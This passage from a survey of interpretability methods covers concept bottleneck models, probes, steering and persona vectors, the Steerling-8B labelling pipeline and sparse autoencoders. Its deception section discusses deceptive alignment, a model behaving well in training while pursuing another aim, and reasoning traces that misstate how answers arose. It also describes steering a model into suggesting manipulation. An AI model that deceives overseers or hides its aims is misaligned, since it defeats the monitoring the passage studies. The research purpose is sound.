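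*Hierarchical, Interpretable, Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Model* (Xie, Cai and colleagues, 2026) keeps much of this method. It uses two of the same prompts, three of the filters and the cubed similarity, with GPT-4 in place of GPT-3. It also adds a second layer of concepts for broader categories, so that the concepts can explain first why the model classified an animal as a dog and then why it classified it as a Tibetan mastiff.

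Accuracies may have risen since 2023 because of better image networks rather than better concept labels. Tapli and colleagues combined four image networks with four vision-language models on 100 ImageNet classes. When CLIP supplied the concept scores, changing the image network raised accuracy from 89.2% to 95.8%. With the weakest image network, accuracy ranged only from 85.6% to 90.1% across the vision-language models.

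### High accuracy with the wrong words

Accuracy is a poor guide to whether concept scores measure the concepts they are named after. When Oikarinen and colleagues had GPT-3 write a new concept list for ImageNet, accuracy stayed within 0.1 points of the original average, but the explanation for the same photograph could involve different concepts. On CIFAR-10, removing every filter used to screen concepts left accuracy almost unchanged, at 86.6%, but the three largest weights for "automobile" were then on the concepts "cars", "car" and "a car".

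The random strings and Roman law terms in the previous section are an extreme case of this. Tapli and colleagues attribute the weakness that allows it to having two linear layers in a row, and they list the label-free bottleneck among the designs that have it. The ImageNet model has 4,505 concept scores for 2,048 activations, which is more than enough concepts for this to happen. The limit of 25 to 35 weights per class restricts how the last layer can combine the scores, but does not ensure that each score measures the concept it is named after.

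As described earlier, a nonlinear step before the concept scores made classification with irrelevant words much less accurate. It also lowers accuracy somewhat with relevant words, and Tapli and colleagues recover part of this loss by distillation, which means training one model to imitate another. They train the last layer to match both the correct labels and the outputs of a linear classifier applied directly to the image features. This raised accuracy on the 100 ImageNet classes from 82.3% to 85.5%, compared with 91.3% for the linear classifier.

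However, that classifier has no information about the concepts. Training the last layer to imitate it rewards the layer for using anything helpful in the scores, whether or not it relates to the concepts the scores are named after. Tapli and colleagues say that their distilled models still need testing for leakage. They also recommend reporting a bottleneck's accuracy alongside its accuracy with an irrelevant concept list, which is easier to do.

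### Comparing machine labels with human labels

A more direct test compares a model's concept scores with human labels. Debole, Barbiero and colleagues did this in *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) and found that models trained on machine-made labels can learn substantially worse concepts than ordinary bottlenecks, by several measures including accuracy.

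Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts Worth Having*, repeated the comparison on four datasets, using each dataset's existing concept list. One dataset contains simple three-dimensional shapes that vary in properties such as colour, and the others contain celebrity faces, the birds and skin lesions. The first number in each cell is the AUC for the concepts, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The second is the F1 score for the final answer, averaged over the classes, where 1 is also perfect.

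| Model | Shapes | Faces | Birds | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bottleneck, all human labels | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.93 / 0.96 | 0.97 / 0.69 | 0.91 / 0.68 |
| LaBo | 0.72 / 0.76 | 0.66 / 0.98 | 0.66 / 0.27 | 0.57 / 0.57 |
| Label-free bottleneck | 0.72 / 0.96 | 0.68 / 0.99 | 0.45 / 0.67 | 0.56 / 0.51 |
| VLG-CBM | 0.68 / 0.49 | 0.62 / 0.98 | 0.91 / 0.60 | 0.50 / 0.43 |

On birds, the label-free model's concept scores were slightly worse than guessing, but it identified the species almost as well as the bottleneck trained with all the human labels. On faces, all three machine-labelled models predicted the person's gender better than that bottleneck but scored far below it on the concepts.

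The human labels for birds are also imperfect, since the two versions that Saralajew and colleagues compared agreed on only about 82% of image–attribute pairs. But that much noise can't explain an AUC of 0.45, or the result on the computer-generated shapes, where a phrase as simple as a colour should have been easy for CLIP.

### Tying concepts to image regions

One likely cause is that CLIP scores the photograph as a whole. If a phrase such as "black beak" gets a high score, the concept layer's training target does not specify that the evidence should come from the beak.

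VLG-CBM, which Srivastava, Yan and Weng proposed in 2024, addresses this by replacing CLIP's scores with the output of Grounding DINO. This model looks for a phrase in an image and draws a box around each match, with a confidence score. An image counts as showing a concept only if the detector finds the concept in it. This raised the concept AUC to 0.91 on the bird dataset, but on the other three datasets VLG-CBM was no better than the label-free bottleneck. Tapli and colleagues add that tying concepts to visible regions excludes more abstract ones, such as context or relations between objects.

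A concept score can match its label without depending on the right part of the image. To test for this, Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model*, drew boxes around the relevant parts of some photographs, set every pixel in the boxes to zero, and measured how much of the concept score remained. They also asked the language model GPT-4o whether the concepts that contributed most to each answer were present in the image.

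| Model | Score left after deletion, birds | Score left after deletion, skin disease | Top concepts judged present, birds | Top concepts judged present, skin disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label-free bottleneck | 87% | 81% | 45% | 47% |
| VLG-CBM | 90% | 89% | 68% | 50% |
| Jeon and colleagues' model | 79% | 66% | 77% | 53% |

VLG-CBM used more concepts that were actually in the photographs than the label-free model did, but deleting the relevant part of a photograph changed its scores even less. The boxes affect which concepts the network learns to predict, but apparently not which part of the photograph it uses to predict them. With birds, a network can do well by recognising the species from its head and predicting the attributes typical of that species, as in the audit by Saralajew and colleagues.

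The deletion figures are not proof on their own, because the boxes mark body parts and a concept such as "black feather" may also be visible outside the box. But *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (2024) found that, for label-free bottlenecks on birds, masking relevant regions had almost the same effect as masking irrelevant ones.

Jeon and colleagues try to correct this during training. Their program cuts each image into patches and uses CLIP to score each patch against each phrase. For each concept, the model learns a prototype, which is a typical set of features for image regions that show the concept. Training penalises concept scores that depend on regions unlike the prototype. After this training, deleting the relevant part lowered the scores more than in the other two models, but on birds most of the score remained. They also note that the method inherits CLIP's biases,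 and that CLIP is not designed to identify fine details within an image.

### Adding a few human labels

In *Concepts Worth Having*, Debole and colleagues use only CLIP's image vectors, not its scores for phrases. They assume that photographs with similar vectors tend to share concepts. If a person labels a few photographs, a program can then spread those labels to others with similar vectors.

The program does this with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that predicts a value for each new point from nearby known values, along with how uncertain the prediction is. It measures the similarity of two image vectors $z$ and $z'$ by

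$$K(z, z') = \alpha^2 \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert z - z' \rVert^2}{2\rho^2}\right),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\rho$ set the scale of the predictions and how far a label's influence reaches. Suppose both equal 1, the prediction for "striped" is 0 before any labels, and a person gives one photograph the value 1. In this simplest case, ignoring errors in the label, the prediction for another photograph is $K$ and its variance is $1 - K^2$. At a distance of 0.5, $K$ is 0.88, so the prediction is 0.88 with a variance of 0.22. At a distance of 2, the prediction is only 0.14 and the variance is 0.98, almost as high as before anyone labelled anything.

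The full method fits one such process per concept, learns $\alpha$ and $\rho$ from the data, and converts the results into probabilities. It then trains a linear layer to predict the class from the concepts, using every training image because all have class labels.

The variances also show where another label would help most. The experiments used people's existing labels in place of an annotator. Each run began with 40 randomly chosen images that had labels for every concept, and added 60 images in each of five rounds, for a total of 340. In each round, the program selected the most uncertain concepts for labeling but did not select the images. The competing methods received labels for every concept on the new images.

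These are the results after the last round, in the same form as before:

| Model with 340 labelled images | Shapes | Faces | Birds | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bottleneck | 0.92 / 0.94 | 0.81 / 0.90 | 0.84 / 0.63 | 0.80 / 0.65 |
| Gaussian process, CLIP vectors | 0.95 / 0.99 | 0.82 / 0.98 | 0.92 / 0.80 | 0.88 / 0.67 |
| Gaussian process, DINO vectors | 0.96 / 0.98 | 0.83 / 0.97 | 0.94 / 0.88 | 0.92 / 0.69 |

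For every dataset, the Gaussian process predicted concepts better than all three models with machine-made labels. On the shapes, 340 images were 0.71% of the training set. The Gaussian process's probabilities were also better calibrated. Its calibration error, which is 0 when concepts are present as often as their probabilities imply, was 0.02 to 0.04, compared with 0.14 to 0.89 for the machine-labelled models and 0.32 to 0.41 even for the bottleneck with all the human labels. Choosing concepts by uncertainty improved the results, but the method still beat its competitors when it chose them at random.

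The bird result probably overstates how well the method works, as it did for Hu and colleagues, if the labels are the usual species-level ones. A random 340 training photographs would include about 165 of the 200 species, so spreading labels to similar-looking birds would mostly mean copying them within a species. The image vectors also come from networks trained on far more data, whereas the ordinary bottleneck was trained from scratch. Linear probes trained on the same vectors and the same number of labelled images are a fairer comparison. The Gaussian process did better than the probes in six of the eight combinations of dataset and image network. With DINO vectors, the probes matched or slightly beat it on faces and skin lesions.

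### A test on skin

Skin images are a good test of what machine annotation requires, because few people outside medicine know the concepts. Oikarinen and colleagues warned in 2023 that their method might do badly on medical data because CLIP lacks specialised medical knowledge. They recommended using human labels wherever they exist.

The skin-lesion results support them. The dataset has about 10,000 images and seven "concepts", which are types of lesion rather than visible properties, and the model classifies each lesion as benign or malignant. The three machine-labelled models had concept AUCs of 0.50 to 0.57, so CLIP and Grounding DINO could hardly match the names to the images. Jeon and colleagues found similar results on skin disease. For each of the three models in their deletion test, GPT-4o judged only about half of the most influential concepts to be present, though GPT-4o may also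 be unreliable on skin disease.

With labels on 340 images, less than 5% of the training set, the Gaussian process reached an AUC of 0.88 using CLIP vectors. CLIP's image vectors therefore held much of the information needed to separate the lesion types, even though prompting its text encoder with their names had failed to extract it. With DINO vectors the AUC was 0.92, about the same as for the ordinary bottleneck trained on every label. DINO learned from images alone, so a text encoder was unnecessary on these data. The medical knowledge came from the experts who had labelled the 340 images.

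Machine annotation thus removes most of the human labelling when the model already links the phrases to the right things in the images. It is hard to tell whether the model does this for a particular list of phrases without some human labels, because good answers are not evidence that it does. A few hundred labelled images are enough to check and, as with the skin lesions, may be enough to replace the machine's labels.

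A person or a model must also still write the list of concepts. A language model can propose thousands of phrases, but it draws them from the class names, not the images. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) argues that such lists can miss how a particular dataset varies, or include concepts that the image encoder can't tell apart. An expert's list can have the same faults, as the example of horses and donkeys in the previous section showed.

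## Named concepts in language models, from 2022

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and calculates a separate list of activations for each token at every layer. Barez and colleagues describe a wave of studies between 2016 and 2019 that used probes to test whether properties such as sentence length or a word's grammatical category could be predicted from these activations. For grammar, researchers could use large collections of text that were already labeled. Since 2022, they have also looked for traits such as flattery or dishonesty, for which they usually have to create the labels. They have also begun to change what a model writes by adding concept vectors to its activations, a method they call steering.

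### Two ways to calculate a concept vector

Let $h_j$ be the activations for text $j$, and let the label $a_j$ be 1 if the text has the concept and 0 if it doesn't. The usual linear probe is logistic regression, which predicts the probability that the concept is present:

$$p_j = \sigma(w \cdot h_j + b).$$

As before, $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training chooses $w$ and $b$ to minimise

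$$-\sum_j \big[a_j \log p_j + (1 - a_j)\log(1 - p_j)\big],$$

which penalises confident wrong predictions most. The concept vector is $w$.

The other standard method, the difference of means, needs no training. It subtracts the average activations of the $n_-$ texts without the concept from those of the $n_+$ texts with it:

$$v = \frac{1}{n_+}\sum_{a_j = 1} h_j - \frac{1}{n_-}\sum_{a_j = 0} h_j.$$

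The two methods can give different vectors for the same labels. Suppose a layer outputs two numbers, and we want a vector for "polite" from four replies:

| Reply | Activations | Score along difference of means | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, polite | (3, 1) | 6 | +1 |
| Long, polite | (5, 3) | 10 | +1 |
| Short, blunt | (1, 1) | 2 | −1 |
| Long, blunt | (3, 3) | 6 | −1 |

The polite replies average (4, 2) and the blunt ones (2, 2), so the difference of means is (2, 0). This direction gives the short polite reply and the long blunt one the same score, because length also raises the first number. A probe with $w = (1, -1)$ and $b = -1$ separates all four replies. It subtracts the second number from the first, which cancels the effect of length because length raises both numbers equally.

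The difference of means works better for steering here. Adding (2, 0) to the activations of the short blunt reply gives (3, 1), the activations of the short polite one. No multiple of (1, −1) does that. A vector that detects a concept well can therefore be poor at changing it.

The difference of means worked because each set had one short and one long reply. With only the long polite reply and the short blunt one, the difference would have been (4, 2), which mixes politeness with length. Researchers try to avoid this by using contrasting pairs. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) subtracts the activations within each pair and averages the differences, which gives the same vector as subtracting the two means.

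Pairs of prompts help only if the two prompts differ in nothing but the concept. In *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026), one prompt in a formality pair asks for a professional email about quarterly performance, and the other asks for a text message to a friend about the quarter. The two also differ in medium and reader, so a vector made from such pairs could partly represent "email". Readers also can't tell from the method's name how a researcher made the vector. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) notes that researchers use "difference of means" loosely, even for a single pair of prompts with no averaging.

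### Which tokens to read

A label often applies to a whole passage, but a language model has separate activations for each token. In *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025) scored each token by the dot product of its activations with a concept vector. In a passage labelled "joy", a few tokens scored very high, but many scored no higher than tokens from passages without joy.

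They therefore detected a concept from its highest-scoring tokens alone, and compared this with other ways of scoring a text. These are the F1 scores on three text collections, using probes on a version of the language model Llama 3.2:

| Evidence used | PERSUADE | El Capitan | GoEmotions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last token | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.21 |
| Average over tokens | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.28 |
| One vector for the whole text | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.35 |
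| Highest-scoring tokens | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| Prompting the model instead | 0.29 | 0.51 | 0.25 |

The choice of tokens made a large difference, so a probe may score low because of the tokens the investigator chose. But even the best method did poorly on emotions.

### A readable concept the model may not use

In the example of the four replies, suppose the rest of the model uses only the second number. The probe would still detect politeness perfectly, but adding (2, 0) would not change what the model writes.

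*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* collects evidence that a probe can predict a concept accurately even when the model does not use it. Probes have recovered linguistic information with high accuracy from randomised representations, and have found features in the activations that the model did not use. One reason is that a token's activations contain information about the token itself. A probe for "medical" could score well by detecting the word "patient", whether or not the model represents medicine as a subject.

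Steering tests a vector's effect directly, provided the test has controls. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* compares each concept vector with random vectors of the same length. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* accepts a set of prompts only if steering a behaviour changes its own score at least 1.5 times as much as steering any behaviour changes another's score. In one of its checks, a random direction hardly changed the scores, even at 7.5 times the usual strength.

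Passing such tests shows that the vector can change the output, but not that the model uses the same direction without steering.

### Persona vectors: from a description to a direction

Few datasets label replies as sycophantic (overly agreeable or flattering). In 2025, a team at Anthropic introduced persona vectors, which can be built from only a description of the trait. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the method, and several later papers describe their own versions.

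The method begins with the name and a short description of a trait, such as "sycophancy: excessive agreeableness and flattery". A language model then writes pairs of system prompts, which are instructions placed before a conversation. One prompt in each pair encourages the trait and the other suppresses it. The model under study answers the same questions with each prompt.

Some answers won't follow their instructions, so another language model grades every answer. *Persona Matters* (2026) combines five versions of each instruction with 20 questions to get 100 answers per side. The grader scores each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait it should show and for coherence, and the paper discards answers that score below 50 on either.

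The program then runs the remaining answers through the model under study, averages the activations over each answer's tokens, and subtracts the mean for one side from the mean for the other. This gives one vector per layer. *Persona Matters* always uses a layer about halfway through the model. *Multi-Trait Subspace Steering to Reveal the Dark Side of Human-AI Interaction* (2026) tries steering at many layers and picks the one that brings out the trait most strongly while the text still scores at least 50 for coherence.

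To steer the model, a program adds a multiple $\alpha$ of the vector to the activations as the model generates each token:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha v.$$

In the textbook's account of a vector for "evil", a multiple of 0.5 makes the model's advice slightly less ethical, 1.5 makes the model suggest manipulation, and 2.5 produces extreme content. A negative multiple suppresses the trait. According to the textbook, nobody has established how far this can go, and some research finds that the effect shrinks again at high multiples.

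The activations at the last token of a prompt, measured along the vector, also predict how strongly the answer will show the trait. A developer could use this measurement to flag an answer before the model writes it, or apply a similar one to training data to find examples likely to shift the model's personality.

A later study in the same textbook made ten vectors, one for each end of five standard personality dimensions. For nine of them, the measured trait changed almost exactly in proportion to the multiple of the vector used. The vectors for "outgoing" and "solitary" had a cosine similarity of −0.84, so they pointed in roughly opposite directions, as expected for opposite traits.

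Once the pipeline exists, adding a trait takes little human work. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) started with 240 traits and used thousands of graded answers for each. In *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026), a language model also writes the trait descriptions and grading rules, so people supply only the trait names and the questions.

The definition of a trait then comes from the models that write and grade the examples instead of from people. If the grader mistakes ordinary courtesy for sycophancy, the vector will include courtesy too. Steering won't reveal the mistake if the same grader scores the steered text, because it will make the same mistake again. People would have to read a sample of the answers to check. The positive answers also come from a model instructed to flatter, which may differ internally from a model that flatters unprompted. The suppressing prompts partly control for this,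 since they are instructions too.

### Deception: when the text doesn't settle the label

A reader can usually recognise flattery in a text. Deception is harder to label, because it depends on what the speaker believed and intended. Suppose a model tells a customer that a shop closes at six, when it closes at five:

| How the sentence arose | Did the model have the right time? | Did it aim to mislead the customer? | Label |
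|---|---|---|---|
| Its information was out of date | No | No | Mistake |
| The customer asked it to play a dishonest shopkeeper | Yes | No | Fiction |
| The customer had said "six", and it agreed | Perhaps | Unclear | Disputed |
| It was trying to make the customer arrive too late | Yes | Yes | Deception |

The sentence is the same in every row. Reading the whole conversation would identify the fiction, but might not distinguish the other three from one another. Checking facts isn't enough either, because a speaker can choose a true sentence to create a false impression.

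A generated label usually records which instruction the model received. For truthfulness, *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* contrasts a request for an accurate summary of an event with a request to make up plausible details. A model that invents details on request isn't deceiving the person who asked, so a probe trained on such pairs might detect invention, or obedience to an odd request, but fail to detect lies.

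Human graders have the same difficulty, because they see the same text. Rereading the sentence about the shop won't show them what the model represented as true, whereas a radiologist who doubts a label can look at the X-ray again.

An investigator can gather indirect evidence. If the model gives the closing time as "five" in 95 of 100 neutral conversations and as "six" only when it would gain from the error, ignorance is unlikely to be the reason. But the changed context might also have changed what the model took to be true. The investigator could instead state the closing time in the prompt and give the model a reason to hide it, but the model may then treat the scenario as a story and play the part it seems to call for. The model's written reasoning might help, though *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* cites several studies in which such reasoning did not reflect how the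 model reached its answer.

Uncertain labels make a detector hard to evaluate as well as hard to train. Suppose a test set has 100 conversations labelled "deceptive", of which 40 are real deception and 60 are role-play. A perfect deception detector would flag 40 and appear to miss most of them. A detector that responded only to role-play would flag 60 and look better. Adding more conversations from the same source would make this wrong ranking look more certain.

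Barez and colleagues warn that safety measures based on behaviour are not robust to deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training while pursuing a different aim. This makes a detector that reads activations attractive, but high accuracy on a test set is evidence only about what its labels record.

### Atlas: labelling a trillion tokens

Developers can train a language model on concept labels, as in a concept bottleneck model, instead of searching a finished model for concepts. Early versions used short lists of concepts. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* cites a 2025 study in which ChatGPT supplied the concepts used to sort reviews and to sort news into categories such as "sport" and "business". A model that writes about many subjects needs a much longer list.

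Guide Labs built the Atlas pipeline to label the training data for its language model Steerling-8B, which has 8 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). This is a far larger labelling effort than those for birds, knees or skin. Counting one label for each concept in each passage, a complete set for Steerling would have about 370 trillion labels (11 billion passages × 33,732 concepts), compared with 3.7 million for the bird dataset.

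Atlas works in three stages. The first describes text without choosing from a fixed list of concepts. Guide Labs sampled 6.6 million documents of web text, academic writing, mathematics, code, and questions with answers, and cut them into 44 million chunks of roughly 150 to 256 tokens. A language model, Mistral Small, gave each chunk about 10 to 15 short tags for its topic, purpose, tone and minor details. This produced about 500 million tags, 14 million of them distinct. Guide Labs chose Mistral Small partly because it formatted its answers reliably, since errors in even 1% of answers would have spoiled almost half a million chunks.

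The second stage turned the tags into a list of concepts. A program converted each tag into a vector and grouped the vectors into 80,000 clusters, so that similar tags such as "missing pet" and "missing dog" should be in the same cluster. Mistral Small rated how well the tags in each cluster belonged together, and the team removed about 17,000 clusters. Mistral Small then wrote a name and a one-sentence description for each remaining cluster. Merging near-duplicates left more than 33,000 concepts.

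The third stage labels the rest of the text. The team trained a smaller network, the annotator, on 2.3 million chunks whose tags had already been matched to concepts. The team then applied the annotator to about 11 billion chunks, or 1.5 trillion tokens.

Atlas avoids some of the gaps in hand-written lists because nobody wrote its list of topics in advance, but the list still reflects the documents and the tagging model. Science accounts for 38% of the concepts, with more than 3,700 in mathematical analysis, geometry and algebra. The team added three short lists for tone, references to demographic groups, and "alignment-relevant" categories, the last of which has only eight labels. Most of the library describes a text's subject, which is of limited use to someone worried about a model's goals.

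### Checking the Atlas labels

Guide Labs checked its own labels, mainly with a language model that rated from 1 to 5 how relevant each tag or concept was to its chunk. A score of 2, meaning "at least minimally present", counted as a success.

| Stage | Average rating | Share scoring at least 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original tags | 3.62 | 97.5% |
| Concepts matched from tags | 3.50 | 98.0% |
| Annotator's predictions on new chunks | 2.94 | 95.5% (chunk averages) |

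The last row matters most because the annotator labelled the text used to train Steerling. Its average score of 2.94 is much less impressive than its success rate, which is based on chunk averages and so can hide individual labels that scored 1. People rated labels for 50 chunks in each of the first two stages, and their scores were about 0.4 points higher than the language model's.

These ratings cover only the labels that Atlas assigned, so they don't measure how many it missed. For the annotator, the team treated a concept missing from a chunk's labels as unknown, not absent. Steerling's own concept loss, which has the same form as the one for logistic regression, instead counts every unassigned concept as a 0, so a missed label trains the model to treat the concept as absent.

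A separate human study tested the concepts' names. For each concept, the team listed words that occur unusually often in its chunks, measured by

$$\text{lift}(w, c) = \frac{P(w \mid c)}{P(w)}.$$

If "goalkeeper" makes up 0.2% of the words in chunks labelled "English football" and 0.001% of words overall, its lift is 200. Nine people tried to name 100 concepts from word lists based on lift. They judged 55% recognisable, 27% borderline and 17% incoherent.

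Eight people then rated candidate names for 34 of the concepts, without knowing where each name came from. Atlas's names averaged 3.98 out of 5, names written by other participants averaged 3.50, and names taken from similar concepts averaged 2.72 or less. This is good evidence that the sampled names fit their word lists, but 34 concepts are 0.1% of the library, and the study didn't test whether the labels were assigned to the right chunks.

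### Supervised concepts, discovered concepts and a residual

Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025), in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, described the design before the model's release. A module sits between the model's main layers and the final layer that chooses the next token. For each token, it calculates a score between 0 and 1 for every concept, multiplies each concept's vector by its score, and adds up the results. In their version, the final layer received only this sum. The released model adds a residual:

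$$h = \hat{k} + \hat{u} + \varepsilon.$$

Here $h$ is the output of the main layers, $\hat{k}$ is the weighted sum for the concepts with Atlas labels, and $\hat{u}$ is the corresponding sum for about 100,000 concepts that the model discovers during training. The remainder is the residual $\varepsilon$.

The Atlas labels apply to chunks, while the model scores single tokens. Training therefore combines the token scores $k_{c,t}$ for concept $c$ into the probability that the concept appears at least once:

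$$k_c^{\text{chunk}} = 1 - \prod_{t \in \text{chunk}} (1 - k_{c,t}).$$

Scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 for three tokens give a result of 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.1 ≈ 0.93. One high score is enough to make the result high, so the model can learn which token expresses the concept without anyone marking that token.

The discovered concepts have no labels. Training adjusts them to reproduce the part of $h$ that the labelled concepts miss, and penalises correlation between the two groups. Guide Labs names a discovered concept afterwards, from the tokens it makes most likely. Examples include British spelling, typing errors and corrupted characters. On the company's measure of coherence, most of these concepts scored 0.20 to 0.30, compared with 0.35 to 0.45 for the labelled ones.

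The final layer is linear, so a token's score is the sum of the three parts' contributions. Suppose the labelled concepts contribute 1.2, the discovered ones 0.5 and the residual 0.3. The concepts then account for 1.7 of 2.0, or 85%. In the finished model, the average share was 87.6%. This figure combines both groups of concepts, so it doesn't show how much of the output depends on the 33,000 with Atlas labels.

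The three parts add up to $h$ even if the concept vectors are meaningless, because the residual is whatever remains. To make the model use the concepts, training leaves out the residual 10% of the time at first and 30% later. The team also tried removing the residual altogether, but kept it because the model was noticeably less capable without it.

### Benchmarks and steering

Guide Labs reports that Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven standard benchmarks. Six models of similar size from other developers, most from 2023 and 2024, had averages between 48.2% and 67.3%, with a mean of 57.8%. All six used more computation. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, Steerling scored 46.4%, similar to Llama 2's 45.9% but far below Llama 3's 65.4%.

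These models also differ in their training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the concept module. Ismail and colleagues made a better comparison by training smaller models with and without the module on the same data. Accuracy was similar, and they describe the module's effect as a "fixed tax" that does not grow with model size. The company's later scaling experiments support this, but only in models much smaller than Steerling.

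The steering results are less encouraging. In principle, a user can steer Steerling without a probe or contrasting examples, because each concept already has its own vector. But after the main training run, about a third of the less common concepts never became active, however strongly the team added their vectors. Guide Labs explains that training had not included such additions.

The company then trained the model to respond, using about 400 million individually labeled tokens. On 72 random concepts, a combined score for expressing the concept and writing well rose from 1.02 to 1.15 out of 2. Before this training, putting the concept's name and description in the prompt had scored 1.16.

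### Whether the labels only make a model look interpretable

One objection to this approach is that training rewards the model for displaying the right concepts, whether or not it reasons with them. The concept module comes after all the main layers, which can use features that nobody has labelled. If the model answers "Paris" and displays "French geography", the concept may have led to the answer, or the main layers may have computed "Paris" first and then activated a concept that fits it. The module's sums would look the same in both cases.

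*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* concedes part of this, stating that the model offers guarantees about specified questions, not "total mechanistic transparency". It gives the example of a variable named "sports" that also carries information about gender. The module would correctly calculate the variable's effect on the output, but the variable's name would leave out part of what it represents. This is the leakage that Mahinpei and colleagues found in image models, and it can occur even when the labels are accurate.

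The module is still useful despite this objection, because changing a concept's score has a known effect on the final layer's output, which isn't true of an ordinary probe. A language model rated how well each sampled concept's name matches the tokens that the concept promotes, with an average of 3.77 out of 5. These ratings are some evidence that the names describe the concepts' effects, but they wouldn't reveal a hidden extra meaning such as gender.

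Guide Labs could run a control like the one Tapli and colleagues recommend for image models. It would train a small version of Steerling on concept labels shuffled between chunks and compare it with one trained on the real labels. If the concepts' share of the output stayed near 88% with the shuffled labels, that share would not show whether the model uses concepts that people understand.

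## Sparse autoencoders and concepts nobody listed, from 2023

Suppose a company uses a language model to shortlist job applications, and an auditor checks whether the model treats applicants unfairly. The auditor lists sex, age, ethnicity and disability, labels 10,000 applications for each, and finds that the model shortlists 40% of every group. But the model marks down career breaks. A tenth of the applicants mention one, and the model shortlists only 20% of them, compared with about 42% of the rest. The audit misses this because career breaks are equally common in all the groups on the auditor's list.

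More labels for the four listed properties wouldn't help, and nobody can label applications for a property they haven't thought of. The result shows only that those four properties make no difference to the shortlisting rate. The model could still treat applicants unfairly based on one of the many other properties of an application.

The auditor needs a method that proposes candidate concepts. ACE did this for images by clustering segments of photographs. For language models, the usual tool since 2023 has been the sparse autoencoder (SAE).

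### How a sparse autoencoder works

An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its own input. Its first half, the encoder, turns a layer's activations $x$ into a list of feature values $z$. Its second half, the decoder, uses those values to build an approximation $\hat{x}$ of the activations:

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

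ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the weights $W$ and the constants $b$ to minimise

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i.$$

The first term is the reconstruction loss, which measures how far the copy is from the original. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the feature values, and $\lambda$ sets its strength. An SAE usually has many more features than the layer has activations, but the penalty keeps most features at zero for any one input. The intuition, as Peng and colleagues explain it, is that a large collection of texts covers many concepts but a single sentence contains only a few.

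Suppose a layer outputs two numbers, and an SAE with three features has learned this encoder:

$$z_A = \text{ReLU}(x_1 - 2x_2), \quad z_B = \text{ReLU}(x_2 - 2x_1), \quad z_C = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 2).$$

Its decoder multiplies each feature's value by that feature's direction and adds the results. The directions are (1, 0) for A, (0, 1) for B and (0.6, 0.8) for C.

| Text about | Activations | A | B | C | Reconstruction |
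|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs | (2, 0) | 2 | 0 | 0 | (2, 0) |
| Contract law | (0, 2) | 0 | 2 | 0 | (0, 2) |
| Cooking | (3, 4) | 0 | 0 | 5 | (3, 4) |

The first activation is positive for texts about dogs and texts about cooking, so it has no single meaning. Each feature responds to only one subject, even though nobody labelled the texts.

The sparsity penalty explains why cooking gets its own feature. A and B could rebuild the third text without C, since 3 × (1, 0) + 4 × (0, 1) = (3, 4), but their values would add up to 7 instead of 5. With $\lambda$ at 0.1 and no reconstruction error either way, the loss would be 0.7 instead of 0.5. The penalty also makes the values slightly too low. Lowering C from 5 to 4.95 adds an error of 0.0025 but reduces the penalty by 0.005, so training lowers the value. Some SAEs therefore drop the penalty and keep only the $K$ largest feature values for each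 input, setting the rest to zero.

Each feature's direction in the decoder is a concept vector that doesn't yet have a name. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) describes an SAE as a set of linear probes without known labels. A person or a language model names the features afterwards by looking at the texts that activate them. According to Peng and colleagues, early studies of a small language model found features for "Arabic text" and "citations in scientific papers". Barez and colleagues write that by mid-2024 researchers were extracting features from models with billions of parameters.

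### What the investigator still decides

An SAE needs no concept labels, but someone has to choose its training data, the layer it reads, the number of features (the dictionary size) and how many of them may be active at once. Each choice affects which concepts can appear.

An SAE's training data matter because it learns features that help it rebuild the activations it was trained on. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) used an SAE that Goodfire had trained on chatbot conversations, at layer 50 of the language model Llama 3.3 70B. It has 65,536 features, but the team found descriptions for only 61,521. They suggest that the others may be missing because, before release, Goodfire removed many harmful features, which could be the ones an auditor needs.

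Dictionary size has a less obvious effect on which features an SAE learns. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of pictures that show one of three shapes in one of three colours. A small SAE might learn six features, one for each shape and colour, and use two of them per picture. An SAE with room for nine can learn one for every combination, such as "blue square", and use only one per picture. The sparsity penalty favours the nine combinations, although most people would say the pictures vary in only two ways.

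Leask and colleagues tested whether this happens in practice by comparing SAEs with between 768 and 98,304 features, trained on one layer of the language model GPT-2. They took features from a larger SAE and added them one at a time to a smaller one. Features unlike any in the smaller SAE mostly improved its reconstructions, so the smaller SAE had missed some information. Other features were finer versions or combinations of ones it already had. When the team trained a second SAE on the feature directions of the first, a feature for "Einstein" split into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others. They doubt that an SAE of any size yields a definitive list of concepts, and recommend trying several sizes to see which suits the task.

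### Detecting concepts that already have labels

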